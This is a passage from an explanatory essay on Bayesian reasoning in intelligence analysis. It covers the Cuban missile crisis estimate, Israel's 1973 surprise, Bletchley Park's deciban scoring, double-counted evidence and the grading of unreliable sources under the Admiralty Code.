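Kent also defended the decision not to revise the estimate before the photographs of 14 October. The CIA's inspector general had found that eight of more than a thousand reports from human observers could be connected with the missiles. Kent thought that at most two or three of these should have given analysts pause, and none of those had arrived by 19 September. Keeley (2022) writes in *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba* that two days later the CIA circulated the first credible report of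 possible Soviet missiles, along with a senior Cuban official's boast that Cuba had atomic weapons. Kent thought the new reports justified at most softening "highly unlikely" and noting a possible danger.

This is far more cautious than the replay's even odds, but Kent and the replay's analysts may have agreed on how much weight the reports deserved. Someone who started at 1 to 100 would have reached 1 to 10 by October, which is roughly what Kent thought the agencies could have written. Or Kent might have given the reports less weight. Without numbers in the estimate, there is no way to tell which was the case, or whether critics should have questioned Kent's starting assumptions or the reading of the evidence.

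Kent was open about the estimators' assumptions. Soviet leaders had been careful in earlier Cold War crises, and the estimators thought they must know how angry Americans were about a communist Cuba. In *The Perils of Analysis*, a critique in the CIA's journal, Smith (2007) found no sign that anyone had tested the belief about what Moscow knew. Smith also noted critics' view that the analysts had asked the right question but dismissed the right answer because little evidence confirmed it. The estimators had apparently not considered that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev might expect working missiles to stop the United States from acting once it discovered them.

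Putting a probability on such an assumption changes the starting odds. Suppose analysts think there is a 2 per cent chance of missiles if Moscow understands the American mood and a 40 per cent chance if it does not. If they are sure that Moscow understands, they start at 2 per cent, and evidence that multiplies the odds by 10 raises the probability to 17 per cent. If they put a 20 per cent chance on Moscow having misjudged the mood, they start at 9.6 per cent (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 40), and the same evidence raises the probability to slightly more than 50 per cent. McCone, unlike Kent, had told officials on 10 August that he thought Moscow would take the risk.

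### When "no invasion" covers two situations

In strategic warning, one hypothesis is usually that nothing dramatic will happen. Zlotnick called this a catch-all because it covers situations that would produce very different evidence. In his example of a big power threatening a small neighbour, "no invasion" might mean that the big power will apply heavy pressure or that it will leave its neighbour in peace.

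Suppose that troop movements towards the border have a probability of 0.9 before an invasion, 0.8 during a campaign of heavy pressure and 0.05 if the big power intends to do nothing. If the analyst thinks pressure and calm are equally probable when there is no invasion, the likelihood under "no invasion" is the average of 0.8 and 0.05, or 0.425. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.425, or about 2.1. But once earlier threats and military alerts have ruled out calm, "no invasion" can only mean pressure. The ratio then falls to 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1, because the analyst has already counted most of what the troop movements show.

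An analyst who misses this will overstate the danger. Suppose the earlier threats had a probability of 0.8 before an invasion or during a pressure campaign, and 0.02 in calm. Their likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.41, or about 1.95. Multiplying this by 2.1 for the troops gives about 4.1, but the correct combined ratio is about 2.2. Evidence that only rules out calm can at most double the odds of invasion here, because calm made up half of "no invasion". To raise the odds further, the analyst needs evidence that distinguishes an invasion from a bluff, which Grabo found tends to come late and be easy to hide.

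An analyst who has no opinion about how "no invasion" divides between pressure and calm cannot give a single likelihood ratio for the troops. The ratio could be anywhere from 1.1, if the alternative is all pressure, to 18, if it is all calm. *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods* (Halpern and Pucella, 2014) examines this problem using coins. Bob has a fair coin. Alice has one coin with two heads and another that lands heads three times in four. Someone tosses either Bob's coin or one of Alice's, and it comes up heads. A prior probability of 1 per cent that the coin was Alice's rises to 2 per cent if she supplied the two-headed coin and to about 1.5 per cent if she supplied the other. Treating Alice's coins as separate hypotheses and adding up the weight of evidence for each gives 3.4 per cent, which is higher than if she had certainly used the two-headed coin. The paper proposes reporting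 the range when nobody can say which coin she would use.

The usual solution is to list pressure and calm as separate hypotheses and let the computer update both. Analysts then have to supply another starting probability, plus another likelihood for every item of evidence. Zlotnick observed that analysts already do something similar informally, switching to a new version of a hypothesis when the original wording stops fitting the evidence. This is reasonable if the new version was plausible beforehand, but it can also let analysts keep a favoured conclusion whatever the evidence.

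### Israel's surprise in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973. Israel's director of military intelligence had warned of war only at about 4.30 that morning, and had expected it to start at six in the evening. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), put much of the blame on "obdurate adherence" to what Israelis called "the conception". This was the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to cripple Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt.

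Under the conception, the starting probability of war was near zero. The conception also tied Syria to Egypt, so analysts who were sure that Egypt would stay out could give little weight to signs of a Syrian attack. The commission found that the conception was by then obsolete in practice, but analysts still used it to explain the evidence. Enemy forces along the front lines were larger than ever before and positioned towards the fronts, and analysts attributed this to defensive preparations in Syria and an exercise in Egypt. The "no war" hypothesis had become broad enough to fit even a huge mobilisation. On 5 October, when the analysts had begun to have doubts, their summary still rated war as "low probability" and even "lower than low".

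The two faults reinforced each other. Suppose that 20 independent reports each favour war by a ratio of only 1.1, because an exercise explains them almost as well. Together they multiply the odds by nearly seven. An analyst who starts at 1 to 20 ends up at about 1 to 3 and might call up reserves, while one who starts at 1 to 1,000 gets only to about 1 to 150. Using a formula would have required someone to state how probable such an unprecedented deployment was if Egypt was only exercising, and the answer might have been lower than the analysts assumed. But the formula would not have corrected the starting odds or the ratios itself. Ministers also had no competing estimate that started from other assumptions, because military intelligence was the only body in Israel doing this work.

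### Deadlines, moving windows and old evidence

The starting odds depend on the period that a hypothesis covers, and that period changes as the work goes on. One of two approaches Schweitzer described is for questions with a fixed deadline, such as whether a country will have a nuclear weapon by 1978. The time left shrinks as the deadline approaches, so the passage of time is itself evidence. Suppose analysts put the chance of an attack in the next 90 days at 30 per cent, with every day equally likely, and 60 days pass without one. The probability of those 60 days passing without an attack was one-third if an attack was coming within the period and 1 if it was not. The odds of an attack therefore fall from 3:7 to 1:7, a probability of 12.5 per cent, even without any new reports. Schweitzer suggested that a coordinator could add the passage of time to the list of evidence for analysts to rate.

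Warning reports more often cover the next 30 days, a window that moves forward with each report. "Moscow intends to attack within 30 days" is a different hypothesis on 15 February than on 15 January, so January's evidence may no longer bear on it in the same way. Zlotnick's example was the Soviet assurance in the summer of 1962 that arms for Cuba were purely defensive. Even an analyst who believed it would not have treated it as permanent, because governments change their minds.

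If the computer keeps multiplying the odds by each item's likelihood ratio, it will treat evidence as permanent even when its value fades. Zlotnick suggested that when analysts first rated an item, they might estimate how quickly it would lose its value. If an item with a ratio of 2 lost half its weight each month on a logarithmic scale, its ratio would be about 1.4 after one month and 1.2 after two. Analysts who could not predict the decay would have to review all their old evidence from time to time, losing some of the convenience of judging each item only once.

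Schweitzer's group chose a simpler solution. For each report, they recalculated from the original starting probabilities, using only evidence from a fixed recent period. If the starting odds of war are 1 to 9 and the evidence favours war by a ratio of 1.5 in each of six months, counting all six months raises the odds to about 1.3 to 1, or 56 per cent, while counting only the last two raises them to 1 to 4, or 20 per cent.

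A cut-off has its own drawbacks. An item counts in full until it drops out, so the probability can change on a day when nothing has happened. Worse, a short span could drop the earlier mobilisation and keep only the lull that Grabo said can come just before an attack. The group also updated the starting probabilities at intervals, which let analysts bring old evidence back in through their own judgment. But if some of that evidence was still within the span, they would count it twice. They would also be adding up the older evidence in their heads, which the formula was supposed to do for them.

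## Judging how strongly an item of evidence counts

Once analysts have hypotheses and starting odds, they need a likelihood ratio for each new item of evidence. In some kinds of work, people can calculate it by counting how often that kind of item has turned up when each hypothesis was true. Political analysts nearly always have to estimate it by judgment.

### Adding up evidence at Bletchley Park

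The best examples of counted ratios come from Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers attacked German ciphers during the Second World War. *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015) explains how Bayes' theorem applied to this work. Alan Turing, the mathematician who ran the section working on German naval messages, wrote it during the war. Britain kept it secret until 2012, and the 2015 text is a typeset edition.

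Turing began with an example whose figures, he said, were probably "hopelessly inaccurate". In it, one man in five dies of heart failure. Two-thirds of these men die in bed, compared with a quarter of men who die of other causes, so a death in bed has a likelihood ratio of 8/3 in favour of heart failure. The ratio is 2.4 for having a father who died of heart failure and 10 for having a bedroom on the ground floor. If the three facts are conditionally independent, together they multiply the odds of heart failure by 64, from 1:4 to 16:1.

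Codebreakers sometimes had thousands of ratios to multiply, so they added logarithms instead. They called a tenfold increase in the odds a ban, and usually worked in tenths of a ban, or decibans:

decibans = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

Evidence against a hypothesis has a negative score. In Turing's example, the three facts score 4.3, 3.8 and 10, which add up to 18.1. Starting odds of 1 to 4 are −6 on the same scale, which brings the total to 12.1, or odds of 16 to 1 again.

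| Score in decibans | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 56% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 10 | 10 | 91% |
| 20 | 100 | 99% |

I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that people could sense. In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979), he traced the unit's name to Banbury, where printers produced tens of thousands of sheets for recording the scores. Good told an interviewer, Banks, that he once asked Turing whether his method was really Bayes' theorem, and Turing answered, "I suppose so."

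The codebreakers could measure the strength of their evidence because it consisted of letters, whose frequencies they could count. In a sample of 1,000 letters of English, Turing found 116 Es and only two Qs. Suppose that a trial key turns a letter of the coded message into an E. If the key is right, the probability of that coded letter is 0.116. If the key is wrong, the letter stands for one of the other 25, and the probability is about 0.035. The ratio is 3.3, or about 5 decibans in favour of the key. A key that produces a Q loses 13 decibans. In one of Turing's examples, nine letters moved the odds on a key from 25 to 1 against to more than 5 to 1 in favour.

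German naval messages were harder. Zabell (2023) explains in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* that the codebreakers looked for stretches of two messages that the Enigma cipher machine had encoded at the same settings. They laid one message above the other and counted the matching letters. Letters match about once in 17 places if the settings were the same and once in 26 if not, so each match multiplies the odds that the settings were the same by 26/17, or about 1.5, and each mismatch lowers them very slightly. But the messages were at most 200 letters long. Over that length, a correct alignment would typically multiply the odds by only about 2.6, and the codebreakers might have 50 alignments to choose from.

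Turing got more evidence from the same letters by scoring runs of matches as single items. If a common word falls in the same place in both messages, several letters in a row will match. Treating the matches in a run of three as independent and multiplying their ratios gives 3.6. The correct ratio is higher because real text produces such runs far more often than independent matches would.

Even in codebreaking, some figures were guesses. Turing imagined three messages of an unfamiliar type, each with V as the 17th letter and G as the 18th. He guessed that the chance of a cipher having this rule was one in five million. The chance of three random messages all having those letters in those positions is one in 309 million, so the odds are about 60 to 1 that the rule exists. If Turing's guess were ten times too high, the odds would still be about 6 to 1. Turing warned that the argument was partly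 fallacious because it considered only a permanent rule or pure chance, and left out other possibilities such as a rule that changes from day to day.

Correct ratios can also mislead by chance. Turing calculated how much the total score would vary if it followed a bell curve. When the evidence is expected to yield 9 decibans in favour of the truth, a ratio of 8 to 1, the standard deviation is also about 9, so the evidence as a whole will point the wrong way about one time in six.

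### From tanks to political remarks

Schweitzer described how intelligence staff used the same approach to identify military units in photographs. Analysts might put the probability of seeing a group of ten tanks at 90 per cent if the unit is a motorised rifle battalion and 10 per cent if it is an infantry unit. The sighting is then nine times as likely with a rifle battalion, so it moves even odds to 9 to 1, or a probability of 90 per cent. If the photograph also shows equipment that is three times as common in infantry units, the odds fall to 3 to 1, still in favour of the rifle battalion. Experienced analysts first estimated the probabilities, and a study of known units later supplemented their estimates.

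A report's likelihood has to include the chance that an instrument got it wrong. *The Role of Plausible Reasoning Within Military Intelligence* (Blunt, Luckie and colleagues, 1967), a study for the US Navy's research office, illustrates this with made-up figures. An enemy uses four types of component, equally common, and only one of them contains a dark square part. A reconnaissance aircraft reports a dark square. If its instruments never erred, the component would certainly be that type. If they instead recognise dark objects 95 per cent of the time, light ones 90 per cent, squares 80 per cent and circles 70 per cent, the probability of that type is only 42 per cent, and the next most probable type has 30 per cent.

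Analysts can't measure the probability of a political act by testing, as they can an instrument's error rates. Blunt and colleagues also worked through a case of this kind, using a chart that converts phrases such as "highly likely" into percentages. In their example, an enemy is building something at a remote site, probably an airfield or submarine pens. A professor with long experience of submarine pens has visited twice, a naval supply company has arrived, and money has come from an office that has paid for every known set of pens but only some airfields. The analyst's ratios in favour of submarine pens are 1.8, 1.4 and 1.8, which together turn even odds into 4.6 to 1. The arrival of 400 labourers, a battalion with heavy equipment and a large shipment of steel doesn't change the odds, because any big construction project needs them.

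Schweitzer doubted that records could ever supply these probabilities for the Middle East. As an example, Schweitzer asked whether Israel's defence minister, Shimon Peres, would be more likely to call troop movements "strictly precautionary" or strictly defensive before a pre-emptive attack, and whether a catalogue of past phrases and attacks would help anyone decide. The analysts could only make educated guesses, and Schweitzer warned against treating their figures as precise.

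### One remark or eleven

The Israeli finance minister's remark about war and scarcity, with likelihoods of 0.99 and 0.80, raised the probability of an offensive only from 10 to 12 per cent. Its likelihood ratio of 1.24 equals 0.9 decibans, close to the smallest weight of evidence that Good thought people could perceive.

Small items of evidence add up quickly, however. Ten independent items of the same strength would raise the probability of an offensive to 48 per cent, and an eleventh would raise it to 54 per cent.

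The rise is spurious when the items repeat one another. If the finance minister is following a line agreed in cabinet and ten colleagues repeat it over the next week, their remarks add no more than the ten bystanders' reports of a single red chip. The correct probability is still 12 per cent, and the other 42 points come from counting one decision eleven times.

### What counts as one item

Zlotnick thought the main technical problem in the CIA's replay of the Cuban missile crisis was deciding what to combine into one item of evidence. The analysts rated events rather than reports, because rating every report would have given too much weight to events that many sources covered.

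An event can also be divided into smaller ones, so Zlotnick's rule was to combine items connected closely enough that rating them separately would be double counting. Successive photographs of work on one anti-aircraft missile site could form a single item, as could broadcasts on the same propaganda theme.

One of the Cuban items combined three remarks from the summer of 1962. Cuban army officers felt that the main danger of invasion would be over by September. A well-informed Cuban predicted that by then the Americans would respect the Cuban flag. The same Cuban, who may have been Che Guevara, described NATO's bases as a belt around the Soviet Union and said that Cuba would soon be the belt's "buckle". The analysts gave the whole item a single likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of missiles, before any discount for doubtful sources. Rating the three remarks separately at 1.5 each would have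 multiplied the odds by 3.4.

Another item covered signs of friction between Havana and Moscow, including Fidel Castro's reported complaints about the "men of Moscow" and Raúl Castro's low-key departure from Moscow after a visit. The analysts thought this friction slightly less probable if Moscow was about to entrust Cuba with missiles, so they gave it a ratio of 1.2 against that possibility.

Combining reports into one item of evidence avoids double counting, but analysts then have to weigh all the reports together in their heads. When the item is very broad, this is little different from making an ordinary overall judgment.

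In Schweitzer's group, several analysts contributed evidence to a master list. Each analyst submitted items in a sentence or two, with the date and source. A coordinator merged them the same day, settled differences in wording and sent everyone the complete list without saying who had contributed what. Analysts then rated the items on their own, ignoring any they thought irrelevant. Analysts who thought two items overlapped were told to rate only one.

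This instruction works for pure repetition. When the overlap is partial, it throws away whatever the second item adds, and an analyst who always keeps the stronger item will tend to exaggerate. The exact rule is to judge the second item on the assumption that the first is already known:

P(E₁ and E₂|H) = P(E₁|H) × P(E₂|H and E₁)

Ignoring a connection between items can also make evidence look too weak, as it did with the runs of letters at Bletchley Park. In an extreme example from Blunt and colleagues, enemy ships in a naval exercise fly either a black triangular flag or a white square one, each half the time. Friendly ships fly either a black square or a white triangle, also each half the time. A ship appears with a white triangular flag. An analyst who rates colour and shape separately gets two ratios of 1 and learns nothing, because half of the ships on each side fly white flags and half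 fly triangular ones. Together, the colour and shape show that the ship is friendly, because only friendly ships fly white triangles.

Blunt and colleagues nevertheless thought that assuming independence might be good enough for most practical purposes, because tracing every connection between items of evidence would take a lot of work and perhaps improve accuracy only marginally. They did not test this. Their view is plausible when the connections are slight and some raise the odds while others lower them, but much less so in a crisis, when one government decision may have prompted dozens of reports.

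### Evidence that can change the outcome

Most evidence is a result of what the other side has decided, as symptoms result from a disease, but some events can influence the decision. In Zlotnick's example, President Kennedy publicly warned several times in 1962 that the United States would take a grave view of strategic missiles in Cuba. An analyst applying Bayes' theorem mechanically might reason that Kennedy was more likely to give such warnings if missiles were coming, and so raise the odds of a deployment. But Kennedy presumably hoped the warnings would deter Moscow, which would lower the odds.

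The theorem can handle this in principle. In a hypothetical set of 100 similar crises, Moscow initially intends to send missiles in 20. The president gives a warning in half of the crises, whatever Moscow intends, and Moscow drops the plan in half of the cases where it meant to send missiles and was warned. Missiles then arrive in 15 crises, 5 of which had a warning. Of the 85 crises without missiles, 45 had a warning. The likelihood of a warning is therefore 33 per cent if missiles are sent and 53 per cent if not, a ratio of 0.63. A warning reduces the probability of missiles from 15 to 10 per cent.

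Most analysts would find those likelihoods unnatural to estimate, because they have to think backwards from the shipment to the warning that failed to stop it. Zlotnick suggested that analysts instead imagine that the odds of missiles were even before the warning and estimate what they would be afterwards. Because R = P × L, and P is 1 when the odds are even, this estimate equals the likelihood ratio. If an analyst thinks a warning would turn even odds into 2 to 3, the ratio is 2/3, and actual odds of 1 to 10 become 1 to 15.

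Zlotnick acknowledged that this shortcut gives up one of the method's main attractions, because analysts go back to judging the hypothesis directly. In 1962, a ratio below 1 would also have moved the odds in the wrong direction, since Moscow sent the missiles anyway.

### When nothing is reported

The absence of an expected event can be evidence, as in the Sherlock Holmes story where the decisive clue is that a dog did not bark. Schweitzer observed that intelligence reports describe changes and seldom mention that things have stayed the same. If analysts rate only the reports they receive, they will never lower the odds of a hypothesis when the signs it predicts fail to appear.

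The finance minister's remark shows how strongly such silence can count as evidence. Taken literally, 0.99 means that the minister was almost certain to make the remark if an offensive was planned. The likelihood of no remark would then be 0.01 with an offensive planned and 0.20 without one, a ratio of 1/20. A month without the remark should therefore have cut the probability of an offensive from 10 per cent to about half of 1 per cent. Few analysts would conclude that from a finance minister's silence, so the analyst probably meant only that the remark was somewhat more probable before a war.

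Likelihoods of 0.099 and 0.08 have the same ratio of 1.24, but with those figures silence would barely change the odds. Analysts who supply only ratios, as in the CIA's early tests, therefore leave out information needed to weigh an absence of evidence.

Schweitzer's remedy was to add an item to the list whenever it seemed necessary, asking how probable it was that "only these events would occur (and be seen)" under each hypothesis. Schweitzer thought this at least partly solved the problem. The words "and be seen" matter because the absence of a report is weaker evidence when the agency is likely to miss the event. Suppose a country would call up its reserves before 90 per cent of attacks and in 5 per cent of other months. If the agency would detect 80 per cent of call-ups, hearing nothing lowers the probability of attack from 10 to 3 per cent. If it would detect only 20 per cent, the probability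 falls only to about 8 per cent.

The phrase "only these events" includes events that the analysts have already rated, so someone who considers the whole list again while answering will count those events twice. Asking about a specific missing sign, such as the call-up, avoids this, but someone has to think of the sign beforehand.

### Likelihoods of zero

Codebreakers could sometimes assign a likelihood of zero. The wiring of the Enigma machine prevented it from encoding a letter as itself, so Bletchley Park could immediately reject any solution in which A stood for A.

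Political evidence cannot rule out a hypothesis with certainty. An analyst may feel sure that a prime minister would never go on holiday just before launching a war. But the holiday may be a deception, the report may be wrong, or the generals may have set a date that the prime minister does not know. If the analyst set the probability of a holiday, given that war was imminent, to zero, Bayes' rule would keep the probability of war at zero even if shelling began.

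Schweitzer's very small number avoids this, but its size matters. Suppose the holiday has a likelihood of 0.2 if no war is coming, and the analyst put the probability of war at 10 per cent before learning of the holiday. If the analyst replaces zero with 0.01, it would take 25 independent items as strong as the finance minister's remark to raise the probability of war above 50 per cent. With 0.0001, it would take 46.

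Counting can also give a possible event a probability of zero. German naval operators picked three-letter groups from a book containing all 17,576 of them, and many groups did not appear in the codebreakers' limited sample. Turing found a way to estimate the frequency of rare groups from the number of groups that had appeared once, twice and so on. Under his formula, the chance that the next group is new roughly equals the share of sightings that are of groups seen exactly once. If 50 of 1,000 sightings were of such groups, the chance would be about 5 per cent. Analysts judging the likelihood of an unprecedented political act have no sample to apply the formula to.

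### How exact the figures need to be

The table follows Zlotnick's advice to repeat the calculation with different figures. It starts from a 10 per cent chance of an offensive and uses items of evidence like the finance minister's remark.

| Likelihood if an offensive is planned | Likelihood if not | Ratio | After one item | After eleven independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 11% | 29% |
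| 0.99 | 0.80 | 1.24 | 12% | 54% |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.41 | 14% | 83% |

An analyst could defend any of the three rows. The choice hardly matters for a single item, but over eleven items it determines whether the report calls war improbable or very likely. The conclusion from the tank photographs depends less on the exact probabilities. If they were 80 and 20 per cent instead of 90 and 10, ten tanks would still make a rifle battalion four times as probable as an infantry unit.

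Differences in the figures matter most when they all lean the same way, as the bias of Phillips's newspaper editors did. At first, the staff at Bletchley Park recorded scores to a tenth of a deciban. Good calculated that rounding to the nearest half-deciban would lose little information, proposed the change, and estimated that it halved the work. Rounding changes a ratio by at most 6 per cent and is about as likely to raise it as to lower it, so the errors largely cancel. But an analyst who expects war may choose a slightly high ratio for every item. Varying the ratios one at a time would not reveal this, so at least one run should lower all of them together and another should raise them all.

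The result of the Cuban replay is sensitive to small changes in the likelihood ratios. Six trusted items, each with a ratio of 1.5, bring the odds on missiles to about even. With ratios of 1.3 the probability would be 33 per cent, and with ratios of 1.7 it would be 71 per cent. Blunt and colleagues quoted Good's view that people can judge whether one probability is larger than another but cannot judge exact probabilities, and should therefore keep an upper and a lower figure for each.

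Zlotnick also advised analysts to find out which figures were responsible if one or two runs contradicted the others or the agencies' agreed view. They could reject the result if those figures were unreasonable, but if the figures were defensible, the analysts might have to rethink the whole subject.

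## Allowing for unreliable and deceptive sources

Analysts usually receive reports of events rather than observing them directly. Ships can dock unreported, and a source can report ships that never docked. In the poker-chip experiments, the students saw each chip themselves. Zlotnick made the game more like intelligence work by imagining a player who turns away while an assistant draws the chips and calls out the colours, sometimes wrongly. The player then has to judge the assistant's reliability as well as the evidence from the chips.

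### A discount for doubtful sources

In the CIA's 1967 model, analysts gave an item a reliability rating, *r*, when they doubted its source. This was their estimate of the probability that the reporting was correct, so they expected 30 per cent of reports rated 0.3 to be true. The model used the rating as an exponent on the likelihood ratio:

R = P × Lʳ

A rating of 1 leaves the ratio as it is. A rating of 0 turns any ratio into 1, so the report has no effect. On the codebreakers' scale of decibans, the rule multiplies the score by *r*, so a report rated 0.5 counts half as much as it would if fully trusted.

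The two Cuban items that Zlotnick printed show the size of the discount. The signs of friction between Havana and Moscow had a ratio of 1 to 1.2 and a rating of 0.8, so the discount changes the ratio from 0.83 to 0.86. The remarks about Cuba becoming the "buckle" had a ratio of 1.5 to 1 and a rating of only 0.5, so their ratio falls to 1.22. Together the two items multiply the odds on missiles by 1.06, compared with 1.25 without the discount. Analysts also need more evidence when they doubt their sources. Multiplying the odds by ten takes about six fully trusted items with a ratio of 1.5, or eleven or twelve half-trusted ones.

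Zlotnick thought some items needed no rating. These included much of the evidence from technical collection, and propaganda when the analyst was asking why a government had made a statement rather than whether it was true. When several reports described the same event, the analysts counted them as one item with a higher rating.

The exponent was meant only for reports not based on any observation, as when the assistant announces a red chip without having drawn one. Zlotnick thought the correction for an assistant who mistakes blue for red was too involved for a non-mathematical journal, but with two colours it is short. Suppose the assistant names the right colour 80 per cent of the time. The probability of hearing "red" is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 with the mostly red box and 0.44 with the other, a ratio of 1.27. If the assistant is right half the time, the ratio is exactly 1, but the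 exponent rule would still give 1.22. If the assistant is right only 30 per cent of the time, a call of "red" favours the mostly blue box.

### How often false reports arise

Zlotnick did not derive the exponent rule from Bayes' theorem. To get a rule for invented reports that does follow from the theorem, one asks how probable the report is under each hypothesis, since the report is what the analyst has actually observed. It can come about in two ways. With probability *r* the source reports what happened, and so reports event E only if E occurred. With probability 1 − *r* the source's reports have no connection with events, and a report of E arises with probability *q*, whichever hypothesis is true. Adding the two gives:

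P(report|H) = r·P(E|H) + (1 − r)q

Dividing this expression for one hypothesis by the same expression for the other gives the likelihood ratio of the report:

[r·P(E|H₁) + (1 − r)q] ÷ [r·P(E|H₂) + (1 − r)q]

The two rules can agree closely. If E has a probability of 0.6 under one hypothesis and 0.4 under the other, and both *r* and *q* are 0.5, each rule gives 1.22. They differ when the event would be strong evidence. Suppose E has a probability of 0.5 under the first hypothesis and 0.005 under the second, a ratio of 100. With *r* at 0.5, the exponent rule gives 10 whatever the value of *q*, but the fuller formula's result depends heavily on *q*.

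| How often an unconnected source would report this event (q) | Exponent rule | Fuller formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.7 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 34 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 84 |

A report is therefore weak evidence if fabricators often tell that story, even if the event itself would be decisive, and strong evidence if nobody would think of inventing it, even if the source is doubtful. The fuller formula also limits the ratio. With *q* at 0.1, the ratio in this example could not exceed 6 even if E were impossible under the second hypothesis, because the source might still have made it up. The exponent rule would give an infinite ratio in that case.

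The *r* in the fuller formula is the chance, before the report comes in, that the source reports what happened. It differs slightly from Zlotnick's rating, which is the share of reports that are true and depends on the hypotheses. In the example with *q* at 0.1, about 92 per cent of the source's reports of E would be true under the first hypothesis, counting reports that are right by luck, but only 5 per cent under the second. So nobody can say what share of such reports is true without already having a view on the question the reports are supposed to help answer.

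### Doubt that counts twice

Zlotnick insisted that analysts should base the rating only on the source, for example its past record or the cloud cover in a photograph, and never on the content of the report. An analyst who let his opinion of the hypotheses affect the rating would be in "a circular rut from which no mathematics can rescue him."

He later described how this happened with Cuba. An analyst might disbelieve refugees who said they had seen missiles near Havana, but Zlotnick suspected the real reason was that the analyst did not believe Moscow would do anything so foolish. It is reasonable to doubt an unlikely story, but the starting odds already include that doubt, so it is a mistake to apply it again to the source. Suppose the odds on missiles are 1 to 10 and a report would have a ratio of 10 if fully trusted. With a rating of 0.5, the exponent rule raises the probability of missiles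 from 9 to 24 per cent. If the analyst cuts the rating to 0.1 because missiles seem improbable, it rises only to 11 per cent. An analyst who does this with every report will raise the probability far too slowly.

Leaving the refugee reports out would have been no better, because a hundred of them would then have counted for no more than one. Zlotnick instead treated them like propaganda. The analyst estimates how much more probable such unsubstantiated reports would be if missiles were on the way than if they were not, without judging whether the refugees are telling the truth.

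The number of reports then becomes evidence. Suppose refugees produce about eight missile reports a month when there are no missiles, and real shipments would raise that to ten. If the reports arrive independently, each one multiplies the odds of missiles by 10/8. Each month also multiplies the odds once by about 0.14, because a higher rate makes a small number of reports less probable. In total, a month with the usual eight reports multiplies the odds by 0.8, which is slight evidence against missiles, and a month with 16 multiplies them by 4.8. But if one rumour in a refugee camp produced the extra eight, they count as a single item of evidence. Zlotnick conceded that the solution was not elegant and wrote that the CIA was looking for others.

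### From what a witness saw to what an analyst hears

A single reliability rating combines several ways a source can be wrong. David Schum, who studied reasoning from evidence in law and intelligence, separated them. Secular Frontier's *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* presents his scheme as a chain that starts from the testimony. The analyst asks whether the witness believed what they said (veracity), whether that belief came from what they sensed (objectivity), and whether their senses were accurate (observational sensitivity). These steps lead from the testimony to the event, which the analyst must still connect to a hypothesis. *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* calls reasoning with such intermediate stages "cascaded inference" and credits the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore with first noticing that most reasoning from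 evidence has this form.

Errors in what a source perceives or reports limit how strongly a report can support a conclusion. Suppose a refugee claims to have seen a strategic missile. A lay witness who sees one recognises it 90 per cent of the time, but one who hasn't will mistake something else, such as an anti-aircraft missile, for one 30 per cent of the time. Witnesses who believe they saw a strategic missile say so 90 per cent of the time, and those who don't will invent one 10 per cent of the time. The probability of the claim is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 if there was a missile and 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 if there wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 2.4, which is the most support the claim can give to any conclusion drawn from the missile's presence. Suppose the witness had a 50 per cent chance of coming across a missile if Moscow was sending them and a 0.5 per cent chance otherwise.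 The sighting itself would have a ratio of 100 in favour of Moscow sending missiles, but the refugee's claim has a ratio of only 1.7.

Separating the links also shows which doubt is worth investigating. If questioning could rule out a mistake about what the witness saw, the ratio would rise from 1.7 to 4.4, whereas ruling out invention would raise it only to 2.0. In this example, an interviewer should therefore focus on the shape and size of the object rather than the witness's honesty.

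Tecuci, Schum and colleagues (2016) brought this approach to intelligence analysis in *Intelligence Analysis Connecting the Dots*. Their list of questions also covers the source's competence, meaning whether it had access to the information and understood it. Tucker, in *From Unreliable Sources*, a philosophical paper on intelligence from human sources, objects that a source need not understand what it passes on. For example, a mole could ask an unwitting colleague to pose as a double agent and feed the enemy "disinformation" that is in fact true. The colleague would think the information was false, but the enemy would still receive it.

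### The Admiralty Code

Intelligence services rarely write down the probability that a source is unreliable or deceptive. Many use the Admiralty Code, a grading system that British naval intelligence devised during the Second World War and NATO later adopted. Each report gets a letter for its source and a number for its content.

| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by independent sources |
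| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

The 2003 NATO text, reproduced in Dragos's *STANAG 2511*, reserves A for "a tried and trusted source" and gives B to one that has succeeded before but leaves some doubt. Icard (2024) points out in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* that the doctrine also tells officers to judge the letter, which grades the source, and the number, which grades the information, independently. If they did, the code would guard against circular reasoning, because an unlikely story could not lower the grade of a good source.

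Officers do not seem to rate a source's reliability separately from a report's credibility. Icard cites a 1968 analysis by Baker, McKendry and Mace of 695 ratings from US Army field exercises, in which 87 per cent fell on the diagonal from A1 to F6. Some matching is natural, since good sources tend to send credible reports, but B2 alone made up 75 per cent of the ratings, and the officers never used 21 of the 36 combinations. *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* (Irwin and Mandel, 2019) suggests that officers are comfortable giving a B2 because it is favourable to the source without looking overconfident. Officers also interpret the words that define the grades differently. In one test that Icard mentions, officers put the probability of something "improbable" anywhere from 0 to 70 per cent.

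Irwin and Mandel argued that such scales hide subjective judgment instead of guiding it. The code does not distinguish a first-hand witness from someone repeating a story, and a source may be reliable on one subject but not on another. They proposed replacing the code with flexible guidelines suited to the context. For example, an evaluator might ask what the source thinks the service wants to hear, or how the information changed as it moved up the reporting chain.

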